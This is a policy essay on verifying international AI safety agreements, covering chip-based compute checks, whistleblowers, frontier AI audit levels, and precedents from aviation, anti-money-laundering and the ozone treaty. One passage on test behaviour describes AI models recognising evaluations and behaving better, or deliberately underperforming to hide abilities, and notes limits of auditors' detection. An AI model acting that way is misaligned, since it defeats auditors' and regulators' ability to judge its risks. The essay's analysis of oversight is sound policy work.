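Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in an undeclared run. If *q* is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence, the chance that *n* checks find evidence is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and uses 314 of them at full speed for a year, for a run of about 10^25 FLOP. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95% of the 314 would have saved one in any 30-day period. That makes *q* about 0.003, and 771 checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run.

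The number of checks needed depends heavily on the threshold. To find a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 60 checks a year would be enough. To find a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, inspectors would have to make 24,300 checks a year, a number equal to almost a quarter of the company's chips.

Shavit calculated that 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips worldwide at 10^25 FLOP, somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employs to check nuclear programmes. The 20 million chips that now exist would require roughly twice as many inspectors if the chips were as fast as he assumed. An inspectorate of that size is affordable, but the technology it would need does not yet exist. Nobody has a proven method for detecting a forged transcript, and inspectors cannot easily distinguish training from other work that some AI chips do, such as climate modelling. Erben and colleagues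 still described this technology as unavailable in 2025.

Later researchers have looked for methods that do not depend on the chips alone. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They found that it would probably be possible to get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses one open problem, which is how to record a cluster's traffic when neither side trusts the other's processors.

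### Location checks built into chips

A chip that reports its location is much closer to practical use than one that logs its work. In a delay-based check, the chip answers a signal sent from a known place, and the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s (Dorsey 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*).

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling chips to China, would require some way of verifying where exported AI chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member of the association, but congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*,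 2026). Congress may include the bill in this year's defence act.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. The bill also allows "periodic" inspections, which are easier to prepare for than random ones. The bigger gaps for a notification rule are that the bill does not cover chips in American data centres and that a chip's location does not show what it is computing. Location checks could keep a register accurate, but officials would still need other evidence of a training run.

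### Whistleblowers

People who work on a secret training run can report it without any new technology. Baker and colleagues count 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these figures leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres. To hide a run, a company would have to keep most of those involved quiet. But employees can report a missing notice only if they know it is missing, so Baker and colleagues suggest letting them see some of their employer's declarations in confidence.

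The EU's whistleblower directive already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. The US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act on 20 May 2026 (Fang 2026, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*). The bill would give people who report breaches of export controls confidentiality, protection from retaliation and financial awards (Rocco, *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). Congress could offer the same to people who report training runs that were not notified. Whistleblowing may become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because developers would need fewer people, and a small, carefully chosen team is more likely to keep a secret.

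### Many sites, old chips and secret projects

Developers can divide a training run among several data centres, each of which may look too small to matter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that improvements in this technique may make it hard to exempt sites with only hundreds or low thousands of chips. The office that keeps the register therefore has to add up all the chips each owner controls, and cloud providers need to report to that office too. Staff disclosures still work, because a run at many sites tends to involve more people.

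Many chips already in use lack the security features that Shavit's scheme requires, and owners may not be able to add them. Tracking new chips reduces the unmonitored share over time, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. A hidden cluster of 13,000 H100s can complete the same run whether the world has 20 million other chips or 200 million.

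Military projects are harder to find than commercial ones. The government that would normally enforce the rule may be running the project, and it can classify the site, choose the staff and keep aircraft away. Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet but could appear as governments recognise the strategic value of advanced AI.

Falling compute needs make all these problems worse. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a model that takes 13,000 chips today would take about 1,400 in two years. At the sixfold rate discussed earlier, it would take about 350. Either way, the site would then be too small for satellites to find reliably. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that checks on monitored chips cannot reveal better training methods that somebody develops and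 uses in a secret data centre. A verification system that works now may therefore remain useful for only a few years unless officials find most of the existing chips in that time.

### Privacy and commercial secrets

Training records reveal far more than registers and customer checks, which show only who controls the chips, how many there are and where they are. Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors would see only hashes, which would protect companies better than the access to code and data that MIRI's draft requires. But the isolated computer that checks the transcripts would become an obvious target for spies.

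The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location checks built into chips would create weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the checks can protect privacy and would not enable government surveillance. The risk depends largely on the design, because a chip that only answers a timed signal gives outsiders much less information and control than one they can inspect or switch off.

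Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate information and power. They would limit it to uses of thousands of chips for months, restrict whistleblowers and interviewers to agreed subjects, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. The limit on size matters most. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that at most about 1,300 known data centres use more than 10 megawatts, but at least 10,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. The intrusion is easy to defend at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but would be much harder to defend at 10^24, because a government would have to look into many more organisations and would still be less confident of finding an undeclared run.

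### Detection at home and between rival states

Within one country, a notification rule at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP can work without new chips. The government needs a register of clusters above about a thousand H100-equivalents, sales records to check it against, customer checks by cloud providers, power to demand documents, and protection and rewards for whistleblowers. Together with serious penalties, these should be enough to get most companies to comply. A company that hides a run to avoid filing a short notice risks a fine and relies on hundreds of people staying silent. Officials only need to be likely enough to catch a hidden run that hiding one is not worth the risk.

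Between rival states, these advantages largely disappear. A government can exempt its own projects, punish employees who talk and supply false records. Its rivals would need to count its chips independently, place meters and inspectors at known sites, have the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice, and gather their own intelligence. Intelligence would probably matter most at first, since it does not require the other side's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that even the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

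With today's methods, the United States and China could probably become fairly confident that neither was using a declared site for a secret run, if each let the other install meters and send inspectors. They would be much less sure about hidden sites, particularly those with fewer than 10,000 chips. An agreement made now should therefore start with the largest clusters and a high threshold, and the two countries should lower the threshold only as they get better at finding smaller sites.

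## What an international safety audit would examine

Even if governments found every large training run, they would not know whether the resulting models were safe. An auditor can assess safety by examining a model, the company that built it, or the regulatory system of the country where the company works. The Beijing signatories wanted an audit of national regulations, but inspectors could not judge those regulations without evidence from the companies and models they cover.

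### Models, companies and countries

An audit of a model tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Governments already run such tests. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier tests by British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But a test result applies only to the version tested, and the company may be running other versions with fewer safeguards.

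Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one component but wrong about the overall risk. A company may control its public chatbot well while its staff use an internal model with wider permissions. A model that passed its tests may become more dangerous when the company connects it to a new tool. And a thief who can copy the weights from a training server can run the model without the public service's safeguards.

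An audit of a country checks whether its rules meet the common standard and whether officials enforce them. IDAIS did not explain why it chose this kind of audit, but there are good reasons for it. A country's rules cover every developer in its territory, including future ones and those that would never volunteer for an audit. Governments are also more likely to accept a review of their laws than a foreign body with authority over their companies. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), who developed the idea of jurisdictional certification, argue that it could reduce a broad range of harms as states come to agree on the risks and on minimum standards.

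Suppose a country outlaws models that help people design biological weapons. Inspectors can read the law and count the officials who enforce it, but to learn whether it works they need audits of companies, which depend on test results from models. If the company audits cannot detect lying, inspectors cannot rule it out when they certify the country.

### How inspectors would audit a country

Neither IDAIS statement describes an audit procedure, but two existing systems suggest one. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how countries oversee air safety, and the Financial Action Task Force assesses countries' anti-money-laundering rules.

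| Step | What inspectors would do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Check that the law requires registration of models and large training runs, disclosure and tripwires | Beijing and Venice statements |
| Powers and staff | Check that the regulator can stop a dangerous model and has enough qualified people | Beijing statement for the powers; inferred from aviation audits for the staff |
| Notices and enforcement cases | Choose a sample and follow each case from filing to decision | Inferred from both systems |
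| Checks at developers | Compare the regulator's files with a company's records, systems and staff accounts | Venice statement for independent audits of developers; inferred for their use in a country audit |
| Findings | Grade the law and its enforcement separately, and let the government correct factual errors | Inferred from money-laundering assessments |
| Time to correct | Agree a deadline for each defect, then check the repair | Inferred from both systems |
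| Appeal | Send disputed findings to people who did not take part in the inspection | Inferred from ordinary legal practice |

A country without a notification duty would fail the audit at the legal review, before any inspector travelled there. The audit should examine the regulator's staff as closely as its powers, because a regulator with strong powers but three employees could do little with the notices it received. Brundage and colleagues observe that most governments struggle to recruit and keep people with the necessary technical skills.

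Inspectors who check a random sample of notices are likely to find common failures but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a regulator received 200 notices in a year and mishandled 20 of them. A random sample of 20 would have an 89% chance of including at least one of those. If the regulator mishandled only four, the chance would fall to 35%, and one of those four might concern the most dangerous model in the country. Notices are short, so inspectors could read all 200, study the files on the largest runs and sample the other files. They would still need another way to find runs that nobody declared.

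Inspectors visiting a developer might pick one notice of a training run, compare the declared compute with the company's records, and ask staff whether the company met the regulator's conditions. The Venice statement says that third-party auditors should have enough access to staff, systems and records to verify a developer's claims. An international team could rely on those auditors' reports and repeat only a few of the checks.

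The time allowed for correction should depend on the defect. A government might hire more inspectors within six months but need a year or more to pass a law. The certificate also needs an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters at companies, such as governance, in depth once or twice a year, with extra reviews after important events. Countries can be reviewed less often because their laws change slowly, but a serious incident or the arrival of a new frontier developer should lead to an early review.

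### What inspectors could measure today

The Venice statement would require developers to make a safety case before deploying any model whose capabilities exceed set thresholds. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot give a novice useful help with a biological weapon, and support the claim with tests of the model's knowledge and evidence that its filters block dangerous requests and that monitoring catches people who get past the filters. An auditor can check each part and look for risks the developer left out. IDAIS wants the analysis to be quantitative, but there is no accepted way to calculate the chance that a model deceived its testers. Companies have nevertheless adopted the term. In September 2026, a day after OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of the need for "very confident safety cases" (Rugaber,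 Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is the closest thing to a ready-made standard. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk and requires a safety framework, a report on each model and reports of serious incidents. In a comparison by Brundage and colleagues, the code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while the California and New York laws fully cover only information security. An auditor can check whether a company followed the code, but it is harder to check whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because each company defines acceptable risk for itself.

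International standards bodies have concentrated on how organisations manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for this, and private certifiers already audit against it. The standard applies to almost any organisation that builds or uses AI, so a certificate is evidence of orderly procedures but does not show whether a particular model is dangerous.

The red lines are the hardest to audit. Nobody has agreed how to measure an "undue" increase in a system's power or a "substantial" increase in someone's ability to design weapons. There is also no agreed measure of a company's safety culture or limit on the probability of a catastrophe. The Venice signatories accepted that scientists still had to build consensus on risks and red lines.

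An audit that began today could examine a country's legal duties and their enforcement, but it could not certify that the country's models were safe. Inspectors could examine the European Union's notification duty. The United States has no such duty, and inspectors there would have trouble assessing the White House's review of new models while the review's rules remain secret.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

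In frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, outsiders with deep access to confidential information rigorously check developers' safety and security claims and practices. In a January 2026 paper, they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much a reader can trust an audit's conclusion. At each higher level, the auditor relies less on the company's own statements.

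| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests several versions of one system and reads some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need skilled probing; undisclosed runs; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to key systems, compute records and staff | Negligence; policies that staff ignore; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed runs; sophisticated fraud |
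| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major runs, if compute records are adequate | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

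At AAL-1, an auditor might report that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, confirms that the model being examined is the one customers use, and checks whether the company followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor could confirm from compute records that there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed threshold. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-4 "treaty-grade" and suggest that it may be needed to verify cooperation between the United States and China, because it should remain reliable even against a well-funded effort to cheat.

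They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers, meaning those whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. This minimum is realistic, since a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, an independent evaluator, already counts as an early AAL-1 audit. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those that have been within three months of the best during the past year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

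Neither AAL-1 nor AAL-2 can detect an undisclosed training run. A country could require the recommended audits of every frontier developer and still have no proof that its companies were declaring their runs as a notification rule requires. International inspectors would have to get that proof from chip registers, power meters and whistleblowers until AAL-3 became practical. The framework also deals mainly with closed models, and only part of it applies to developers that publish their weights.

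Brundage and colleagues set four conditions for success:

- Standards must be high enough to prevent audits from becoming a box-ticking exercise.
- The number of auditors must grow quickly without a loss of quality.
- Companies must have strong reasons to take part. Insurers could help by basing their terms on audits, and governments could require audits of the AI systems they buy.
- Researchers must develop the technology for the two highest levels.

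One proposal for maintaining audit quality is a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal also aims for nearly all frontier developers to take part, because otherwise careful companies would bear the cost of audits while those with the weakest safety practices avoided them. A country audit could help if its standard required countries to make company audits compulsory by law.

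### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York has such a requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini explains that the developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably needed for the work, including unredacted versions of documents it has published in part. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* states that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report.

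Lawyers describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, plus an assessment of the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the text as requiring an audit of compliance with one section, on frontier AI frameworks. The narrower reading would make the audit much weaker, because each developer writes its own framework and could pass by keeping a few modest commitments.

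The Illinois audits may also never begin. Mintz (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft in the US House, would combine third-party audits with a three-year block on state laws about AI development. If Congress passed it in 2027, the block might cover the first two Illinois audits, depending on how the final text defined such laws.

### Evaluators inside companies and the White House Accord

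The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in November 2026 could see decisions as managers make them, whereas an annual auditor has to reconstruct them from documents and people's memories. This arrangement would come close to AAL-3 if the evaluators could examine every system and report to an outside body. But evaluators who spend years with a company may start to share its assumptions. Rotating them and paying them from outside the company would reduce this risk.

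The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers more companies than Illinois's law seems likely to, but with less force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An external auditor assesses the controls independently, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

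This structure is sensible and broader than a test of a single model. But the accord creates no legal duties, and the signatories agreed to develop the standards among themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking or had previously promised some of the steps. The text allows for later laws based on the same steps.

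The timetable is also awkward, because auditors will start before they have a complete standard to audit against. Stan reports that the companies have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for technical controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the same date, quite possibly before any auditor has finished.

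### Immature science and models that behave differently under test

Trump defended self-policing partly by arguing that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models. Much of the research supports this concern. Brundage and colleagues find that some benchmarks are poor, that some test questions may have leaked into training data, and that the results of adversarial testing depend heavily on the testers' skill. Even without mature science, an auditor can still establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, reported bad results and followed its own release rules. A company that fails these checks probably deserves less trust on harder questions.

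A more serious problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, or deliberately perform badly to hide an ability. An AAL-1 auditor has little defence against this. At AAL-2, the auditor can look for signs of it in the model's internal workings and remove the safeguards to see what the model does without them. These methods make detection more likely but cannot prove that a model has no hidden abilities. An audit report should therefore state which abilities the auditors looked for, how thoroughly they looked and when the result expires. Because a clean result does not prove that a model is safe, a regulator should treat it only as a reason for lighter supervision.

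A company might tune its model to an auditor's questions if it could see them, so Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that the company cannot observe. A government might similarly tidy its files before an inspection, which is a good reason for international inspectors to choose their cases after they arrive.

### Too few auditors, and who pays them

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would add less than 1% to the cost of a $140 million training run and would equal about 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the Illinois audit duty. There is a shortage of people who understand both the technology and auditing and who do not already work for a developer.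 A lead auditor can subcontract specialists in biology or computer security, but there may not be enough good auditors when six large companies hire them in the same month.

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who is too strict, which puts pressure on auditors to be lenient. Illinois's ban on financial interests does not remove this pressure, because the developer still hires the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before auditors can take jobs with companies they have examined. At AAL-3, auditors' funding would have to come from a source other than the companies they audit, such as a public fund that is financed by a levy on developers and assigns the auditors. An international body would face the same pressure if one powerful country supplied most of its budget, so countries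 should pay fixed shares and have no say in who inspects them.

### Access to secrets and standards written by incumbents

Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and potential buyers. AI auditors could use similar methods, such as reading documents on the company's premises or using a monitored computer that prevents copying. OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test a system that protects both the model and the test questions, but so far only on small models that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

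Export controls may prevent international inspectors from seeing some of the information, because they are foreign nationals. National auditors could examine that information and report to the international team, which could then make a few supervised checks of the underlying evidence. Friendly countries would probably accept this, but rivals would have reason to suspect the national auditors of protecting their own side and would want something closer to AAL-4.

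Incumbents could also shape the standards to suit themselves. The White House Accord makes this more likely by letting six companies write best practices that may later become law. These companies know more about frontier models than most officials, so excluding them would make the standards worse. It would be better to let them propose technical methods, publish the drafts, and give the final decision to a public body that also hears from smaller companies and outside researchers. Open-weight developers need particular attention. Fortune reports some of them fear customers will move to closed models that appear to have government approval, and an international certificate could have the same effect if its tests suited only closed models.

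### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, who signed the Beijing statement, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a rival design. The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a given harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer covered by the law would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would write the detailed rules, examine their clients and compete to find better or cheaper methods. The government would check the results and could withdraw a licence.

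Using private regulators is a good answer to the complaint that government standards are too slow. An agency may need years to change a technical rule, while a private regulator could change its tests within days of a new attack. The private regulator could also pay enough to recruit people who would otherwise work for a developer. The government would only have to revise its targets, which should change less often than the testing methods.

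The design depends on the government's ability to measure results, which is hardest for the risks that matter most. Officials can't count the AI catastrophes a regulator has prevented the way they can count road deaths, so they would have to assess its methods. That would take much of the technical expertise the design was meant to spare them. Developers would also have a reason to choose a lenient regulator. Brundage and colleagues leave more control with public authorities. Under their proposal, private auditors would do most of the auditing, but governments would set minimum standards and punish negligent audits.

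An international audit could work with either model. In a country with licensed private regulators, inspectors would examine how the government grants licences, how often it checks the regulators' work, and whether it has ever refused or withdrawn a licence. They would also need to visit some of the developers, because private regulators could miss what their clients were doing even if the government's records showed diligent supervision.

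## Evidence from aviation, finance and the ozone treaty

Countries already submit to outside assessment of how they oversee airlines and banks, and some lose business after a poor assessment. Trager and colleagues modelled their certification proposal for AI on these systems and a similar one for shipping. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, instead agreed to ban trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined.

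### How ICAO audits aviation authorities

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) began auditing states in 1999, after a rise in accidents during the late 1980s and 1990s. By January 2025 it had audited 187 of its 193 members, according to ICAO. Its auditors examine whether a government's aviation authority can oversee airlines, and do not inspect the airlines themselves.

The auditors work through standard questions, 790 of them in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one of eight elements of a safety system. Five elements cover what a state must set up: an aviation law, detailed regulations, a funded authority, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three cover what the state then does, which is to license operators, keep watch on them and resolve safety problems. The state's score is

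EI = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100,

where EI stands for effective implementation. If a government can't produce enough evidence that it complies, the answer counts as unsatisfactory. It can close the finding only by repairing every defect and letting ICAO check the repair.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* shows that the average score of 159 states rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. The average for the five elements that measure setting up an oversight system rose by 9.6 points, compared with 3.7 points for the three that measure carrying out oversight. The lowest score was for resolving safety problems, which rose from 55.1% to 57.1%. Governments under audit seem to find it easier to pass laws and train inspectors than to make airlines fix safety problems.

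States also do not improve steadily. In repeat audits, 50 scores rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15. ICAO treats this as a sign that its programme works, although more than two in five of the results were worse. Fatal accidents have fallen since 1999 while traffic has grown. ICAO credits the audits together with better technology and other oversight measures, but their effects are hard to separate because almost every country has had an audit.

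ICAO cannot ground planes. Its most serious finding, a "significant safety concern", means that a state is letting someone operate below minimum standards in a way that creates an immediate risk. ICAO sends the details to all its members, which decide for themselves what to do. At the end of 2024, nine such concerns remained open in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe, according to ICAO (2025). Governments can also postpone audits. Between 2022 and 2024, they asked to postpone about 30% of the separate aviation security audits, often too late for ICAO to schedule another country instead.

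### The American rating

National governments impose the penalty. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines fly to the United States, seek to do so, or carry passengers under an American airline's flight code. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the rating measures a country's ability to meet ICAO standards, so the United States does not impose its own rules. The FAA places countries that meet the standards in Category 1 and those that do not in Category 2.

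A policy statement in the Federal Register (2022) sets out the FAA's procedure. At least once a year the FAA ranks countries by risk, using ICAO's findings among other evidence. It may first raise its concerns informally. Once it notifies a country of a safety concern and an upcoming reassessment, it holds that country's flights to the United States at their current level. After the assessment, the foreign authority can show what it has corrected, and both sides sign a record of which findings remain open. A country placed in Category 2 gets a corrective plan and can ask for another assessment when it thinks it is ready.

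The first assessments, in the early 1990s, found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities examined. By 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, which the FAA calls "broad evidence of the program's effectiveness". This comparison somewhat overstates the programme's success, because the FAA removes a country from the list after two years without flights, code-sharing or technical assistance. A country that fails its assessment and gives up on the American market is therefore eventually left out of the count.

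### Mexico, from downgrade to recovery

The FAA reassessed Mexico between October 2020 and February 2021 and downgraded it to Category 2 on 25 May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add any, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own codes (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment*, 2021).

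Mexico's government promised to recover the rating within four months, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico continues to fall short on aviation safety*, but it took almost 28 months. In mid-2022, after the seventh review, an unnamed official told the newspaper Milenio that Mexico had fixed 28 faults but that the Americans had found more than 20 new ones. Mexico News Daily reports that the remaining concerns included the authority's budget and its hiring of suitable staff, which are harder to fix than a missing regulation. The FAA sent experts to Mexico several times to help, and restored Category 1 on 14 September 2023 (*Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*, 2023).

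The cost was substantial, according to industry estimates. In August 2022, Aviación al Día (2022) reported that a tourism business council and a university research centre had calculated Mexican airlines' losses at $460 million and 2.3 million passengers. By June 2023, the head of Mexico's air transport chamber put the loss above $1 billion, according to Madry (2023). Aeromexico could not fly newly delivered planes to the United States, and Volaris had to freeze several new routes while foreign competitors expanded.

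Mexico's recovery may not last. By August 2026 the FAA was assessing the country again, and El Financiero's *EU evalúa de nuevo a la AFAC* (2026) attributed the renewed risk of a downgrade to budget cuts and a shortage of qualified staff. In October a US audit listed 21 gaps for Mexico to close by December, according to The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026). El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026) reports that Mexico keeps its rating until a final decision in February 2027. The government has responded by giving its aviation authority more money and 100 extra staff, according to airliners.de's *FAA-Herabstufung*. So the threat of losing access does lead a government to spend more on its regulator, but once it has passed, it may neglect the regulator until the next inspection.

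### When exclusion costs little

Thailand's experience suggests the pressure depends on how much business a country stands to lose. ICAO published a red flag against Thailand on 18 June 2015, and the FAA downgraded the country later that year. Thailand got the red flag removed in October 2017, according to *Thailand red flag lifted*, a notice from its aviation authority, CAAT. It did not regain its FAA Category 1 rating until 22 April 2025, after a reassessment that produced 36 findings (CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade*).

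ICAO's flag was a warning to every country that received Thai planes, while the American rating affected the US market. Thai Airways had ended its loss-making US flights shortly before the downgrade, and even after the upgrade it had no immediate plans to resume them, according to ch-aviation. Thai airlines therefore had little reason to press the government to act quickly, though other things may also have slowed Thailand down.

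Research on other countries is consistent with this. Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin (2021), in *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia*, cite a study of the Philippines in which the American downgrade had a minimal effect on aviation, while the European Union's subsequent ban clearly reduced tourism. For Malaysia, which the FAA downgraded in November 2019, they estimated a GDP loss of 722.5 million ringgit, less than 0.1 per cent of the economy. This estimate comes from a simulation. They measured how passenger numbers changed in six countries with past downgrades, compared them with twelve other countries, and fed the result into a model of how Malaysian industries buy from one another.

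In the Philippine and Indonesian cases, one market's decision also spread to another. The FAA downgraded Indonesia in April 2007, and the EU banned the country's airlines within months. Several importing countries that trust the same assessment can therefore do far more damage than one, without having to negotiate a joint penalty.

### Grey lists and capital flows

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It checks compliance through mutual evaluations, in which officials from other countries grade a country's laws against 40 recommendations. They separately grade its results against 11 "immediate outcomes", such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money.

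A country with poor results usually has a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF can place it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, with an agreed action plan, and will remove it only after a visit confirms that the reforms are in place. The "black list" is for the most serious cases, including North Korea and Iran, and can bring countermeasures from other governments. Grey-listing carries no formal sanction, but it does damage because banks and investors face more checks and more risk when they deal with a listed country, and may stay away.

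Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated this damage in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used a machine-learning method to choose control variables from a long list of economic and political measures. They found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, a far larger loss than any in the aviation studies. The figure may be too high because countries often get into trouble with FATF while their politics or public finances are deteriorating, which also drives investors away. The method can only correct for deterioration that the variables capture.

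Estimates based on payments are smaller. In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki examined records from SWIFT, the network that banks use for international payment messages. Grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. The two studies measure different things, so both could be right. However, the payments data do not suggest a general collapse in a listed country's financial ties.

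The pressure has produced legislation. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still had serious difficulty making them work. In an experiment called *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the rules in practice by posing as customers and sending more than 7,400 emails to firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. International rules required those firms to identify their customers. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all.

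Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy international pressure, followed the rules more carefully than firms in rich countries. This suggests that pressure can work, but that the countries setting the rules can escape it. Rich countries had written most of the standards and had little to fear from a list they largely controlled.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol limited the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of products that contained the chemicals. A non-member could avoid these bans if the members found that it fully complied with the treaty's controls.

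The members also considered banning goods made *with* CFCs that no longer contained any, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. They concluded that this was impractical because customs officers could not tell which solvent had been used. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI, covering goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. This may be even harder to enforce, since software used to design a product may leave less of a trace than a solvent.

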